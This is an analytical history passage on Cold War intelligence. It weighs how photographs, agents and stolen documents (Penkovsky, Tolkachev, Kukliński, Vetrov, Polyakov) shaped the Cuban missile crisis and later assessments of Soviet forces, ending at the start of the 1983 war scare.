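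At the end of August McCone left for his honeymoon on the French Riviera, but he kept arguing by cable that the Soviet Union might put missiles in Cuba. On 7 September he called this a hunch. On 16 September he pointed out that a crew might make a missile ready within hours once a site had been cleared and a small concrete pad poured, and that a working SA-2 network would stop American aircraft from seeing it. On 20 September, after reading the estimate, he suggested that Khrushchev might accept the risk because a base in Cuba would be a strong bargaining chip in every other dispute.

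McCone was right, but his evidence was weak. The Soviets had already sent the SA-2 to several other client states without sending ballistic missiles, so analysts had good reason to expect anti-aircraft sites in Cuba even if no ballistic missiles were coming. McCone's point about the number and cost of the sites was stronger, but still only suggestive. The historian Max Holland, writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2005), adds that McCone seems to have been wrong about the purpose of the sites. The Soviets did plan to have them ready before the ballistic missiles, but to defend against air attack, because Khrushchev believed that camouflage would hide the missiles from cameras. Even with hindsight, the analysts in the CIA's 1967 test thought missiles unlikely as of mid-September.

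McCone was also a poor advocate. He was a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration, and in August he had proposed faking a provocation at the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. Kent later remarked that even if McCone had stayed in Washington to press his "intuitive guess", the whole intelligence board and the president's four most respected experts on the Soviet Union would still have opposed him. His reasoning also could not have identified where pilots should fly. But it did lead him to demand flights over the whole island, which mattered a good deal in October.

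### The agents' reports

The CIA received several hundred reports of Soviet weapons in Cuba, some describing intercontinental missiles, before August 1960, when the Soviet Union had not yet sent any weapons there. Richard Lehman, a CIA officer who reviewed the agency's performance in November 1962, counted 211 reports of missile activity in its files from before 1962, all of them false or mistaken. Keeley (2022), in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, gives the usual count of inaccurate reports for 1961 and 1962 as about 3,500, but he objects to calling them inaccurate because many of the sources had correctly described anti-aircraft or short-range missiles. No report of a ballistic missile in Cuba could have been right before 8 or 9 September 1962, when the first ones arrived by ship.

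The CIA tried to sort the reports by checking them against photographs. Between the end of May and early October its photographic centre examined 138 of them. Only three described missile activity that the interpreters could not connect with anti-aircraft or coastal defence missiles, and the pictures contradicted all three. In mid-August the agency ordered its current-intelligence staff to publish nothing about missile bases until the photographic centre had checked it. These rules were sensible because so many reports were wrong, but they also stopped a true report from going further without a photograph. Soviet planners made the sorting harder by leaking true details through exile groups that the Americans already distrusted.

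At Sagua la Grande, in central Cuba, analysts set aside a suspicion that later proved correct. In late August, refugees' reports led them to mark four farms there as possible missile sites. Photographs from 29 August showed an SA-2 site nearby, so the analysts changed the entry to a confirmed anti-aircraft site. Soviet troops later brought ballistic missiles to the same district, but no agent or refugee report of them reached Washington. American aircraft photographed the missiles on 17 October.

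The reports about San Cristóbal, in the west, were better. On 12 September, three or four days after the first missiles docked, a man in Havana saw a Soviet convoy with about twenty long trailers. He said they were the longest he had ever seen in Cuba, 65 to 70 feet, and that their canvas-covered loads hung over the ends. He drew the outline for his interrogator before he was shown any photographs of missiles, so the photographs could not have influenced his drawing. He then picked out a Soviet medium-range missile from a set of them. The CIA distributed his account on 21 September. On 27 September it received a second witness's account of a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal on 17 September, which matched the first in many respects. These reports took about ten days to arrive because agents on the island relied largely on secret writing sent by post, and refugees could talk only after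 they had escaped.

Some other sources were right but of little use. Castro's personal pilot boasted on 9 September that Cuba had many mobile ramps for intermediate-range rockets. Lehman called this the first good information on the offensive buildup, but the pilot did not say where the ramps were.

The CIA learned where to look from an agent of the lowest grade, an observer it had recruited under Operation Mongoose, its covert programme against Castro. In a message in secret writing, he described "very secret and important work", which he believed involved missiles, on an estate in the hills of Pinar del Río province, and he named the towns around the area. Between 1 and 3 October analysts combined his message with the convoy sightings and wrote a new target card. In it they asked for photographs of the land between San Cristóbal, San Diego de los Baños, Consolación del Norte and Las Pozas,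 and told the interpreters to look particularly for the SS-4, a Soviet medium-range missile.

Those four towns form a rough trapezoid of about 750 square kilometres, less than one per cent of Cuba. The card therefore narrowed the search by a factor of nearly 150, or a little over 7 bits, leaving the camera to supply almost 10 of the roughly 17 bits needed to pick out a single square kilometre. The analysts did not fully trust the agent. But if there were missiles somewhere in Cuba, then even if he had only an even chance of being right about the place, each square kilometre inside the trapezoid was more than seventy times as likely to contain them as before he wrote. The San Cristóbal missiles were inside the trapezoid. The Sagua la Grande missiles were outside it, as were the sites the Soviets were building near Guanajay for a longer-range missile.

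Keeley, a CIA historian writing in a journal for retired intelligence officers, thinks it unfair to judge the agents by their reports from before there was anything to see. He argues that once the missiles had arrived in Cuba, the agents "could not have performed much better". The dates support him on San Cristóbal, but his case is weaker for Sagua la Grande.

### The gap in the photographs

American aircraft photographed western Cuba on 29 August and not again until 14 October. Republicans called this the photo gap. Holland attributes it to a White House meeting on 10 September.

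The flight of 29 August had found eight SA-2 sites, and a second on 5 September found three more. Meanwhile one U-2 had strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin and another, flown by a pilot from Taiwan, had gone down over China. Rusk feared that losing a U-2 over Cuba would bring condemnation abroad and calls for an invasion at home. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was suspicious of the CIA after its failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs the year before. That morning he asked the committee that planned the flights whether anyone involved might want to provoke an incident. The CIA wanted one long flight to photograph the parts of central and eastern Cuba it had not yet covered. Rusk proposed splitting it into four. Two would stay over international waters, and two would cross small parts of the island and leave quickly. Robert Kennedy asked Rusk whether he had no guts but accepted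 the compromise, and the president approved it the next day.

None of the four flights went near San Cristóbal. Completing them also took a long time, because the CIA sent up a U-2 only when it expected clouds to cover less than a quarter of the target area. A flight on 17 September brought back no usable pictures. Further flights followed on 26 and 29 September and on 5 and 7 October.

A CIA memorandum of February 1963 blamed the delay solely on the weather. Clouds did cover much of Cuba during the delay, which explains why four short flights took four weeks. But the weather doesn't explain the gap in coverage of the west, because none of the approved routes passed over San Cristóbal. Holland argues that the administration hid its own part in the delay for years, and that McCone went along with this before Congress.

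On 29 September the Americans launched a Corona satellite, which returned its film to earth in capsules, and included western Cuba among its targets. The satellite's camera could not resolve objects as small as missiles or their equipment. Keeley sees the attempt as a sign that officials were now taking the agents' reports seriously.

McCone returned to Washington in late September, and in early October he saw a map of the areas the flights had missed. On 4 October he told the committee that oversaw Cuban operations that nobody could say whether the Soviets were building an offensive base, because nobody had looked at the western end of the island for over a month. The next day he told Bundy he thought missiles were probable. Bundy replied that the Soviets would not go that far. On 9 October the committee heard an estimate that a U-2 over Cuba had one chance in six of being shot down, and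 recommended a single quick flight over the west. The president agreed. Bad weather delayed the flight until 14 October, when Air Force Major Richard Heyser took 928 photographs in six minutes.

Accounts differ on why the U-2 flew over San Cristóbal. Keeley thinks that the agents discovered the missiles and the flight merely confirmed them, and Lehman wrote that planners used the target card in drawing the route. But McCone said in December 1962 that it would be wrong to give the impression that the flight went there because anyone suspected ballistic missiles. The memorandum of February 1963 partly reconciles these accounts. The planners wanted to find out whether the SA-2 sites in the west were working, and they drew the route to cover the suspected area as well. McCone's insistence on principle seems to have won permission for the flight, and the agents' reports helped to decide its route.

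The agents' reports fell short of a discovery. The CIA did not then consider them credible enough to print in its own publications. The committee also planned to propose more flights if the first drew no fire, until it had covered all of western Cuba, so a later aircraft would probably have found San Cristóbal even without the trapezoid. The agents' reports may have led to the missiles being found some days or a couple of weeks sooner.

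The whole gap lasted longer, but it delayed discovery by at most four weeks, because recognisable equipment did not reach the San Cristóbal area until 17 or 18 September. Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the crisis, thinks that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would not have changed the situation facing Kennedy. Holland considers the possibility of a later discovery more important. If the flight had come a week or ten days later, Kennedy would have learned of the missiles and of their readiness to fire at the same time, and might have felt forced to attack or to settle on worse terms.

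### Identifying the missiles

The film reached the photographic centre on the morning of 15 October, and by late afternoon an interpreter had announced that it showed medium-range missiles. The first pictures showed canvas, tents and trucks. According to a CIA memorandum from the next day, the most important objects at the first site were six covered trailers about 80 feet long. A second site five nautical miles away had four vehicles that looked like equipment for raising missiles upright, and one of the trailers was lined up with one of these vehicles.

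The trailers were longer than the Soviet SS-2, a missile with a range of about 650 kilometres, would have needed. Their lengths fitted both the SS-3, with a range of about 1,300 kilometres, and the SS-4, with a range of about 2,000, so the measurements alone could not identify the missile. From western Cuba, an SS-3 could reach Savannah, New Orleans and seven American bomber bases, while an SS-4 could reach Washington and eighteen bomber bases. By 18 October the analysts had concluded that the missiles were SS-4s.

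Trailer lengths helped analysts identify the missiles only because other sources had already given them something to compare the lengths with. Sidney Graybeal, who ran the CIA's missile and space division, later described these sources. U-2 photographs of Soviet test ranges showed what the launch site for each type of missile looked like, and telemetry from test flights showed how far each type could fly and how heavy a payload it could carry. Neither source covered how soldiers would operate a missile in the field, including how long a crew would take to set it up, fuel it, spin up its gyroscopes and fire it. Graybeal got that from Soviet army manuals that a Soviet officer had photographed.

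Analysts could also identify a missile from its launch site alone. Near Guanajay, Soviet crews were pouring concrete for launch pads and building control bunkers and underground fuel storage. The site closely resembled ones in the Soviet Union that the Americans associated with the SS-5, which could fly about 4,000 kilometres, so the analysts concluded that SS-5s were on their way. They never photographed one in Cuba, because the ships carrying the missiles turned back after Kennedy announced a naval blockade.

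Two intelligence committees and the CIA's photographic centre pooled all this in a series of reports for the president's advisers. They completed the first, the *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), on 18 October, and the State Department later published the series. The estimates changed quickly:

| Date | SS-4 launchers | Time crews needed to fire | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
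| 18 October | 8 at two sites | Up to 18 hours | Operational |
| 20 October | 16 at four sites | About 8 hours in an emergency | One site perhaps fully ready, the others due by 1 November |
| 28 October | 24 | 6 to 8 hours | All fully operational |

Each launcher had two missiles, and the evaluation of 19 October gave crews four to six hours to fire the second after the first.

The analysts also used their knowledge of the procedure to judge Soviet intentions. In their supplement of 20 October they noted that three launchers and five missiles at one San Cristóbal site were still bunched together in a field. If the crews had wanted to be able to fire immediately, they would have moved the launchers to their firing positions. The analysts concluded that the Soviets were working urgently but systematically to make whole regiments fully ready, and had not tried to get a few missiles ready first.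 This helped officials judge whether Khrushchev was preparing to attack.

### Oleg Penkovsky

Graybeal's manuals came from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. Officially he worked for a state committee that managed scientific contacts with foreigners, which gave intelligence officers cover for stealing Western technology and allowed him to travel. On 20 April 1961 he arrived in London at the head of a delegation of six, intending to offer himself as a spy. His host, the businessman Greville Wynne, helped him reach British intelligence. The CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, then ran him jointly.

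Penkovsky talked to his handlers at length on trips to London and Paris in 1961. In Moscow he photographed secret documents and passed on more than a hundred rolls of film. The CIA circulated copies of the documents under the codename IRONBARK and his own reports under CHICKADEE. McAuliffe notes that many of the evaluations of the missiles in Cuba drew on IRONBARK.

Sources like Penkovsky were very rare. For years, British analysts of Soviet weapons had relied on German technicians who had come home from Soviet laboratories, and on air attachés in Moscow, whose reports O'Daly found contained much about surveillance but few facts. Penkovsky reported that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the American air force maintained, but according to Absher, officials gave him too little credit until satellite photographs confirmed it. Since the satellites would have shown this anyway,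 his report was probably not decisive in correcting the exaggerated figures.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, arrested Penkovsky on 22 October 1962, the day Kennedy told the world about the missiles. A Soviet court convicted him and Wynne the following May, and Penkovsky was shot. He had never warned the CIA that missiles were going to Cuba.

Absher makes the usual case that Penkovsky was decisive. He thinks interpreters used the manuals to work out when each site would be ready, so Kennedy knew how much time he had for diplomacy before he would need to use force. Kennedy's advisers did care about the timing. On 16 October Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said any attack must come before the missiles became operational, according to a memorandum in CIA's *Crisis, 16-28 October 1962*.

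Fischer (2021), in *Penkovsky, the Spy Who Tried to Destroy the World*, rejects nearly all of this. He argues that writers have exaggerated Penkovsky's contribution and in places falsified it, and that Kennedy's advisers denied that Penkovsky's information had given them more time. He adds that some Soviet missiles were ready for combat two days before the Americans found the first site. He also presents Penkovsky as a dangerous man who hated the Soviet system. Penkovsky devised a plan to blow up Moscow, urged the West to start a preventive war, recommended assassinating Khrushchev, and sent false reports during the 1961 Berlin crisis that the Kremlin was mobilising for war.

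The evaluations support Fischer on timing. By 18 October, three days after the discovery, the analysts were telling officials to treat eight launchers as operational. Kennedy took four more days to announce the blockade, so he was not relying on a grace period revealed by the manuals. Holland's fear of what might have happened if Kennedy had found the missiles ready also looks a little less justified, because Kennedy spent most of that week deliberating on the assumption that some of them were.

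Penkovsky's manuals most likely provided an estimate of the hours between an order to fire and a launch. Photographs do not show how long fuelling takes. An air force planner could use the estimate to work out whether bombers might destroy a missile before its crew could fire it. But the estimate fell from 18 hours to about 8 within two days, and it is hard to point to a decision that would have gone differently without it. The interpreters could have recognised the SS-4 from its length and from pictures of Soviet sites. Penkovsky made the analysts more confident and more precise, but the claim that he was decisive, in the sense of changing a decision, remains unproven.

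Some of Penkovsky's reports were false. At the time, Graybeal and Herbert Scoville, the CIA's deputy director for research, became suspicious of some of his later reports and wondered whether the Soviets had caught him. Fischer says that the KGB let Penkovsky go on spying for at least ten months after it first suspected him, and that a senior CIA officer believed the Soviets were by then manipulating him without his knowledge.

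This gives good reason to distrust what he said about the Kremlin's plans, since his handlers could rarely check it and he wanted a war. The manuals deserve more trust because analysts could compare them with test-range photographs and telemetry, and in October with the trailers and erectors in Cuban fields, and the KGB controlled none of those channels. A source can lie about a leader's intentions and still hand over a genuine document. The CIA kept his documents separate from what he told his handlers, which made it easier to believe the documents without believing his claims.

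### The warheads

Nobody found a nuclear warhead. On 18 October the analysts had no positive evidence of any in Cuba but advised officials to assume that they could be there. A day later they identified a bunker near Guanajay as a probable storage site and a well-guarded port at Punta Gerardo as a place where ships might be unloading nuclear weapons. The port turned out to handle missile fuel. An early clue was that photographs from May, before the security fences went up, showed the same kind of tank trailers. On 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, the analysts wrote in their eighth supplement that they still had "no direct knowledge" of warheads on the island.

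The human sources did no better. In one report the CIA distributed on 21 September, a senior Cuban official boasted that his country had everything, "including atomic weapons". He said this in early September, but the first warheads did not arrive until 4 October. Several refugees also correctly described short-range battlefield rockets, which the photographs had not confirmed by 19 October. The officials in Washington who were planning an invasion that month did not know that nuclear warheads for these rockets were also in Cuba, which Soviet veterans disclosed thirty years later.

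## Weapons data and war plans from agents in place

An agent in place could copy information that photographs could not show, which engineers and staff officers kept on paper in guarded buildings. American cameras could count missile trailers in a Cuban field, but they could not show the steps a crew would follow to fire a missile. A satellite photograph of a Soviet fighter on a runway shows its length and the shape of its wings, but not how far away its radar can detect a bomber, which kinds of jamming will defeat it, or what the designers plan to replace it with ten years later.

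In early 1977 President Carter and his CIA director, Stansfield Turner, greatly admired the KH-11, a new satellite that sent pictures to the ground almost at once. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a book about the spy Adolf Tolkachev, points out in The Washington Post's *How a ‘billion dollar spy’ stole Soviet secrets and helped the U.S* (2015) that satellites could not see inside a filing cabinet. In the same weeks Tolkachev was looking in Moscow for an American to whom he could offer documents that a satellite could not photograph, and the CIA would not answer him.

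Tolkachev was one of four agents whose cases show what such access could supply:

| Agent | Post | Spied for | Years | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolf Tolkachev | Radar designer at a Moscow institute | CIA | 1978–85 | Executed 1986 |
| Dmitri Polyakov | Officer, later general, in the GRU (Soviet military intelligence) | FBI, then CIA | 1961–80 | Executed 1988 |
| Ryszard Kukliński | Colonel on the Polish General Staff | CIA | 1972–81 | Escaped to the United States |
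| Vladimir Vetrov ("Farewell") | KGB officer collecting Western technology | French security service | 1981–82 | Executed 1985 |

### Tolkachev's documents

Tolkachev first approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station in January 1977, knowing only that the man's car had American plates. CIA headquarters forbade a reply because the KGB often sent false volunteers, known as dangles, to expose CIA officers and expel them. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), a history drawn from the CIA's files, describes more than a year of further attempts. In December 1977 Tolkachev handed over two typed pages on aircraft electronics. Headquarters found them interesting but unlikely to do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, which was its test for taking the risk. The test made some sense, because the KGB would be reluctant to let a dangle give away anything so damaging. In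 February 1978 the Pentagon happened to tell the CIA how much it wanted information on Soviet aircraft electronics and weapons control. A CIA officer telephoned Tolkachev the following month and met him on New Year's Day 1979, when Tolkachev delivered 91 pages of notes.

He shared an open office with 24 people and borrowed most of his documents from the institute's library. At lunch, while his wife was at work, he took them home under his coat and photographed them with an ordinary Pentax camera clamped to the back of a chair. Miniature cameras that the CIA built for him needed more light than he had, and almost all his early films from them were unreadable. He could take fewer papers in summer, when his clothes hid less. For a few months from December 1979, he could not take secret documents home because the institute made staff leave their building passes at the library when they borrowed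 them. It dropped the rule after women on the staff complained that it stopped them shopping at lunchtime. In June 1980 he handed over almost 200 rolls of film at a single meeting.

The documents covered radars, missiles and aircraft that the Soviet Union was still developing. In March 1979 a senior military reader reported that everything Tolkachev had supplied agreed with existing photographs and intercepted communications, and thought that satellites and intercepts would not provide the new details for many years, if ever. A year later, the CIA noted in an evaluation that it had never understood Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in such detail until years after their deployment. Tolkachev also reported the results of tests in which Soviet engineers tried to jam their own fighters' radars. The Americans had wanted those results for years and had no technical means of getting them.

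The American military could check the designs by building them. Keeler, a physicist and naval reservist whom the Air Force recalled to help, describes in *Verifying Tolkachev* how one officer turned some of the stolen blueprints into working hardware at his home laboratory, under armed guard. The officer could then go to the head of Air Force procurement and have a contract changed to cut back any improvements beyond what the Soviet equipment called for. A fabricated radar design would probably have failed this test. A working copy shows that the engineering is sound, but it does not prove that the Soviets meant to put the radar into service.

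### What the documents were worth

According to Hoffman, the CIA asked the Air Force for a broad estimate of how much research and development money Tolkachev's material had saved, and the answer was "somewhere in the neighborhood of $2 billion". *The Billion Dollar Spy* (Dujmovic 2016), a CIA historian's review of Hoffman's book, dates the estimate to mid-1980 in one place and to 1982 in another. The earlier date fits better, since the Air Force gave the figure before anyone had looked at the film from June 1980.

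Hoffman's article describes no calculation behind the number, but the military evaluations suggest where the savings came from. An engineer who has an enemy radar's specifications can design a jammer for that radar alone, instead of one that can cope with every plausible version of it. The evaluators thought Tolkachev had cut the time needed to develop countermeasures by at least 18 months, and by as much as five years for one system. They also credited him with a complete change of direction on a $70 million radar. Keeler's figure of more than a billion dollars doesn't confirm the Air Force's estimate, because he was counting procurement and the two figures measure different things.

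Such estimates depend on what the Air Force would have spent without him, which nobody could observe. The CIA had asked for a number to show its own agent's value, and the Air Force wanted his reports to keep coming. Much of the public evidence has also passed through the CIA. Hoffman, in *Documents*, says that his book draws partly on 944 pages of operational files that the agency reviewed and redacted before giving them to him, though it did not restrict how he used them. Actual changes to American weapons programmes are better evidence of Tolkachev's value than the dollar figure. In December 1979 the Defense Department told the CIA that his information had led the Air Force to completely reverse direction on an electronics package for one of its newest fighters.

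The West would have learned some of the same facts later through other channels. American receivers could record a radar's signals once Soviet pilots were flying with it, though the pilots might reserve some settings for wartime. Captured equipment reveals more, but its owner knows about the loss. After the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew his MiG-25 to Japan in 1976, American specialists took it apart, and the Soviets began re-equipping their MiG-25s. Tolkachev then supplied details of the modified version. The KGB did not stop him until 1985, and the CIA estimated in a 1980 memorandum that even if he were caught, the Soviets would need eight to ten years to replace what he had compromised. His documents also covered the MiG-29, a fighter that entered service in the early 1980s, according to *Billion Dollar Spy' Is the Real Story of the Only Russian Agent* (2025). Western air forces could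 examine MiG-29s freely after October 1990, when reunified Germany inherited East Germany's, but waiting for them would have taken about a decade.

Hoffman sees a further sign of Tolkachev's value in the record of American fighters, which shot down 48 Soviet-built aircraft over Iraq and the Balkans without a loss in air combat. He accepts that this had many causes. Iraqi pilots were less well trained, mostly flew older aircraft, and had little help from radar aircraft like those that guided the Americans. The record is therefore weak evidence of how much one engineer contributed. Tolkachev's information might have changed the outcome of a war with the Soviet Union, but no such war took place.

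Fischer (2015), a former chief historian of the CIA who has also attacked Penkovsky's reputation, argues that the KGB invented Tolkachev. In a letter to the *Washington Times* he relies on the memoir of Rem Krasilnikov, the KGB general responsible for dangles, who likened the hunt for whoever betrayed Tolkachev to a search for a black cat that was not there. Fischer also suspects that Tolkachev's first name, Adolf, was a joke, and repeats a KGB claim that the first thing Tolkachev asked the CIA for was *Mein Kampf*. In Royden's account, however, Tolkachev asked for the book in April 1983, more than four years after the first meeting, along with a Bible and the memoirs of Golda Meir, the former Israeli prime minister. Intelligence services do give away true secrets to establish a double agent, but handing over years of advanced radar work would have been extraordinary, so Fischer's theory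 is very unlikely.

### Assembling the Warsaw Pact's war plan

Weapon specifications usually come from one institute, but a war plan may be spread over hundreds of papers. In a discussion published as the Wilson Center's *Assessing Warsaw Pact Military Forces* (2014), Joan and John Bird, former CIA analysts who collected the agency's reports on the Warsaw Pact, said people kept asking to see the document containing the Pact's plan for war with NATO. The CIA never obtained such a document, but its analysts combined reports from several sources and had a reasonably clear picture by about 1968.

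A CIA memorandum of June 1968 describes the Warsaw Pact's war plan as the agency understood it. Forces already in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland would attack first, with Czech and Polish commanders leading their own national forces. Divisions from the western Soviet Union would then take over the offensive. An earlier plan had relied on those divisions from the start, but Soviet troop cuts in the early 1960s had probably made that impossible.

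The study by editors Bird and Bird in *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces* distinguishes several types of stolen document. Field manuals and lectures from the General Staff Academy described current doctrine. Critiques of exercises showed how officers applied it, and articles in classified journals discussed changes that the Soviet forces might never adopt.

An analyst who confuses the last type with the first can misread a genuine document. Parkinson's *Penkovskiy's Legacy and Strategic Research*, a CIA article from the early 1970s, gives an example from the papers Penkovsky photographed. A top-secret article of 1960 proposed destroying NATO's armies, command centres and cities with nuclear missiles, leaving Soviet ground forces to march through the rubble. The article looked authoritative because it appeared in a journal with a very restricted readership of senior officers. But the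 journal printed personal opinions, only two other contributors to the collection supported the proposal, and a series of generals attacked it. Anyone who had only that issue would have badly misjudged Soviet doctrine.

Analysts could test some of these papers against events. According to a 1961 article, large units in the western Soviet Union could finish mobilising in 10 to 12 days. Before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Soviets took about two and a half weeks to carry out a partial mobilisation and reinforcement, though they could set their own pace. Analysts also used the documents to decide what to look for. After reading that the chief of Soviet air defence wanted a long-range anti-aircraft missile, they watched for one, and his remark helped them judge the purpose of a system that later appeared.

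In the 1970s NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated over mutual cuts in their forces in central Europe, and American officials wanted to know about the Pact's training, supplies and support units. Bird and Bird found that satellite pictures showed very well how many forces the Pact had deployed and what its weapons looked like, but that the answers to these questions came from new human sources. Kukliński's papers in particular helped analysts judge whether the Pact could supply its ambitious offensive, and revealed shortfalls in readiness and differences in quality between Pact armies.

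Stolen journals also let the analysts follow a Soviet debate about opening a war with a massive air attack across the whole European theatre. The Soviet air forces reorganised between 1978 and 1981. Satellites and intercepted communications could have detected the reorganisation, but without the journals analysts would have had to guess its purpose, and only several years after the debate began. *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces* is meant to showcase clandestine reporting and omits the contribution of signals intelligence, so it is good evidence that the documents were useful but much weaker evidence that they were indispensable.

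### Kukliński and martial law

Kukliński wrote to the American embassy in Bonn in 1972 and spied for the CIA for nine years. As a planner on the Polish General Staff he handled both Polish and Soviet papers, and in 1979 he assisted the Soviet defence minister at the signing of the statutes that would put the allied armies under Soviet command in wartime. Joan Bird recalled that the CIA could hardly keep up with translating his material. Analysts had worked out the main lines of the war plan by 1968, so his reports mostly added detail to their account, corrected it and kept it up to date.

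In 1980 the independent trade union Solidarity began to challenge communist rule in Poland. In early December Kukliński warned that Soviet and allied troops were preparing to enter the country under cover of an exercise. Carter cautioned the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the troops stayed out. But Kukliński's warning may have made little difference, because the Americans had other evidence of the preparations and the Polish party leader was telling Brezhnev that an invasion would set off an uprising.

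He also worked on the Polish government's plan to crush Solidarity through martial law, and passed details to the CIA as it developed. In early November 1981 he learned that the authorities knew of a leak, and the CIA smuggled him and his family out. On the night of 12 December General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the Polish leader, imposed martial law. Soldiers and police arrested thousands of Solidarity members and cut the telephone lines. The United States had not warned the union, and it imposed its main sanctions afterwards.

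The CIA had restricted Kukliński's reports to a handful of officials, so most analysts of Poland never saw them, and many people in Washington worried more about a Soviet invasion. The plan for martial law also lacked the date, which analysts most needed. Kukliński could report the preparations, but Jaruzelski had not yet made the decision when Kukliński left. Jaruzelski settled the date only in the last days, and even Soviet leaders were unsure on 10 December that he would go ahead. Other signs were public. Jaruzelski had become party leader in October while remaining prime minister and defence minister, and the army was sending small groups of soldiers into towns and villages.

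It is also unclear what the Americans should have done with a better warning. If warned, Solidarity might have gone into hiding, or it might have resisted and given the Soviets a reason to intervene. The Polish authorities soon realised that Kukliński had fled and that Washington must have the plan. Jaruzelski later said that he had taken the American silence for acquiescence. If so, the theft of the plan may have made the crackdown a little easier, because the Americans had a chance to object and did not.

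### The shopping lists of Soviet spies

Polyakov and Vetrov worked for the organisations that stole Western secrets, so they could report what the Soviet Union lacked. Polyakov began passing information in New York in 1961 and continued for nearly two decades, rising to general. Time's *Death of The Perfect Spy* reports that his briefings and photocopies filled 25 file drawers at the CIA. The Moscow Times' *Ames' Russian Victim Was U.S. Spying 'Jewel'* recounts that they included a list, several inches thick, of the military technologies that Soviet spies were seeking in the West. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official under Ronald Reagan, used the list to argue for tighter export controls.

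Vetrov had trained as an engineer and evaluated stolen technology for the KGB. In 1981 he contacted the French security service through a businessman. Over the next year he handed over some 4,000 documents, including Soviet requests for particular Western products, assessments of the results, and the names of more than 200 officers collecting technology abroad. President François Mitterrand told Reagan about him in July 1981. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, and other governments also expelled Soviet officials.

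Western engineers who took apart Soviet electronics could sometimes recognise copied American circuits, but only after the copying had succeeded. Polyakov's and Vetrov's lists showed what the Soviets wanted next. Analysts would have struggled to work this out, since a general knowledge of Soviet weaknesses was not enough to identify which of thousands of products customs officers should stop. The two men served rival agencies, so the broad agreement between them made it less likely that either list was a plant. The names Vetrov supplied changed decisions most directly, because governments needed them to expel the right people. It is harder to say whether the expulsions slowed Soviet weapons programmes much.

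Dujmovic calls it a persistent myth that the CIA used Vetrov's lists to plant faulty software that blew up a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. He says officials discussed such operations until 1986 but never approved one, largely for ethical reasons.

Praise for Polyakov needs similar care. James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, called him "the jewel in the crown" in August 1994, months after the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had betrayed Polyakov to the KGB. The agency was under attack for missing Ames and had good reason to honour the agents it had lost. We Are The Mighty's *Tophat was the USA's highest ranking mole inside Soviet intelligence* also credits Polyakov with information that helped Richard Nixon exploit the split between Moscow and Beijing. But Soviet and Chinese troops had fought openly on their border in 1969, so Nixon did not need a spy to know that the split was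 serious, though Polyakov could have told him how the Soviet military saw it. Polyakov's technical reports, including ones on anti-tank missiles, are a better guide to his value, but nobody has published enough of them to test it.

### How the access ended

Vetrov caused his own downfall. In February 1982 he stabbed his mistress in a parked car and killed a man who came to the window. He went to prison for the murder, and the KGB later discovered his spying. Tolkachev and Polyakov, by contrast, were betrayed by Americans.

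The CIA had prepared Edward Lee Howard, a new officer, to handle Tolkachev in Moscow, then dismissed him in April 1983 after he failed to satisfy its security investigators. Howard met the KGB in Austria in September 1984 and April 1985, and Royden has little doubt that he betrayed Tolkachev at one of these meetings. On 13 June 1985 the KGB seized a CIA officer on his way to meet Tolkachev, whom it had already caught.

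Howard's betrayal alone would have been enough to expose Tolkachev, but Ames also gave the KGB his name. Ames had run the CIA branch that guarded its Soviet operations against penetration, and began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985. That June he identified nearly every important Soviet source he knew of. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, wrote to the KGB in October and named three of its officers who were working for the Americans, but Ames had already exposed all three. Hanssen had also told the GRU about Polyakov in 1979, but the Soviets left him free for years. After retiring in 1980, Polyakov worked as a civilian in the GRU's personnel department, with access to its employees' files, according to Iofe Center's *Polyakov Dmitry Fyodorovich*. The KGB arrested him in 1986.

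Case officers in Moscow had taken great care over each meeting, sometimes leaving a pop-up dummy in a car seat to fool the KGB men following them. These precautions did not protect agents from a colleague in Washington who could read all the files, and by the end of 1986 the CIA had lost nearly all its Soviet agents. The FBI did not catch Ames until 1994 or Hanssen until 2001.

For several years the CIA had no comparable human sources in Moscow. New volunteers appeared, but some were under KGB control, and the CIA passed tainted reports from them to policymakers. Satellites and signals interception still provided intelligence on Soviet forces, and the old documents remained useful for a time. A Pentagon task force was still working through Tolkachev's papers in about 1990. By then Soviet and American inspectors were visiting each other's missile sites under the 1987 treaty eliminating their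 intermediate-range missiles, and communist governments were falling across eastern Europe. Former members of the Warsaw Pact later opened many of their military archives, so historians can now read plans like those Kukliński risked his life to copy.

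## Learning what the other side fears: Gordievsky and the 1983 war scare

In the early 1980s Soviet officials kept saying that the United States was preparing for nuclear war, and Western governments had to judge whether the Soviet leaders believed it. This was harder to establish than the contents of a war plan, which a spy could copy, as Kukliński did, because leaders may exaggerate their fears in public and may not all share them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, provided part of the answer.

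### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Leonid Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, told a KGB conference in Moscow that the United States was "actively preparing for nuclear war". They announced an operation to detect the preparations in time, called RYAN after the Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, cites KGB annual reports for 1981 and 1982 that corroborate the operation's beginnings.

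The KGB and its east European allies tried to list what a Western government might do before a surprise attack. According to East German files cited by Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), officers were to look for signs such as unusually full car parks in Washington, officials abruptly leaving dinners, blood drives, museums closing to move their exhibits to safety, and the mass slaughter of livestock. The KGB also had a computer model that weighed some 40,000 military, political and economic factors. The model put Soviet power by 1984 at 45 per cent of American power, according to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015).

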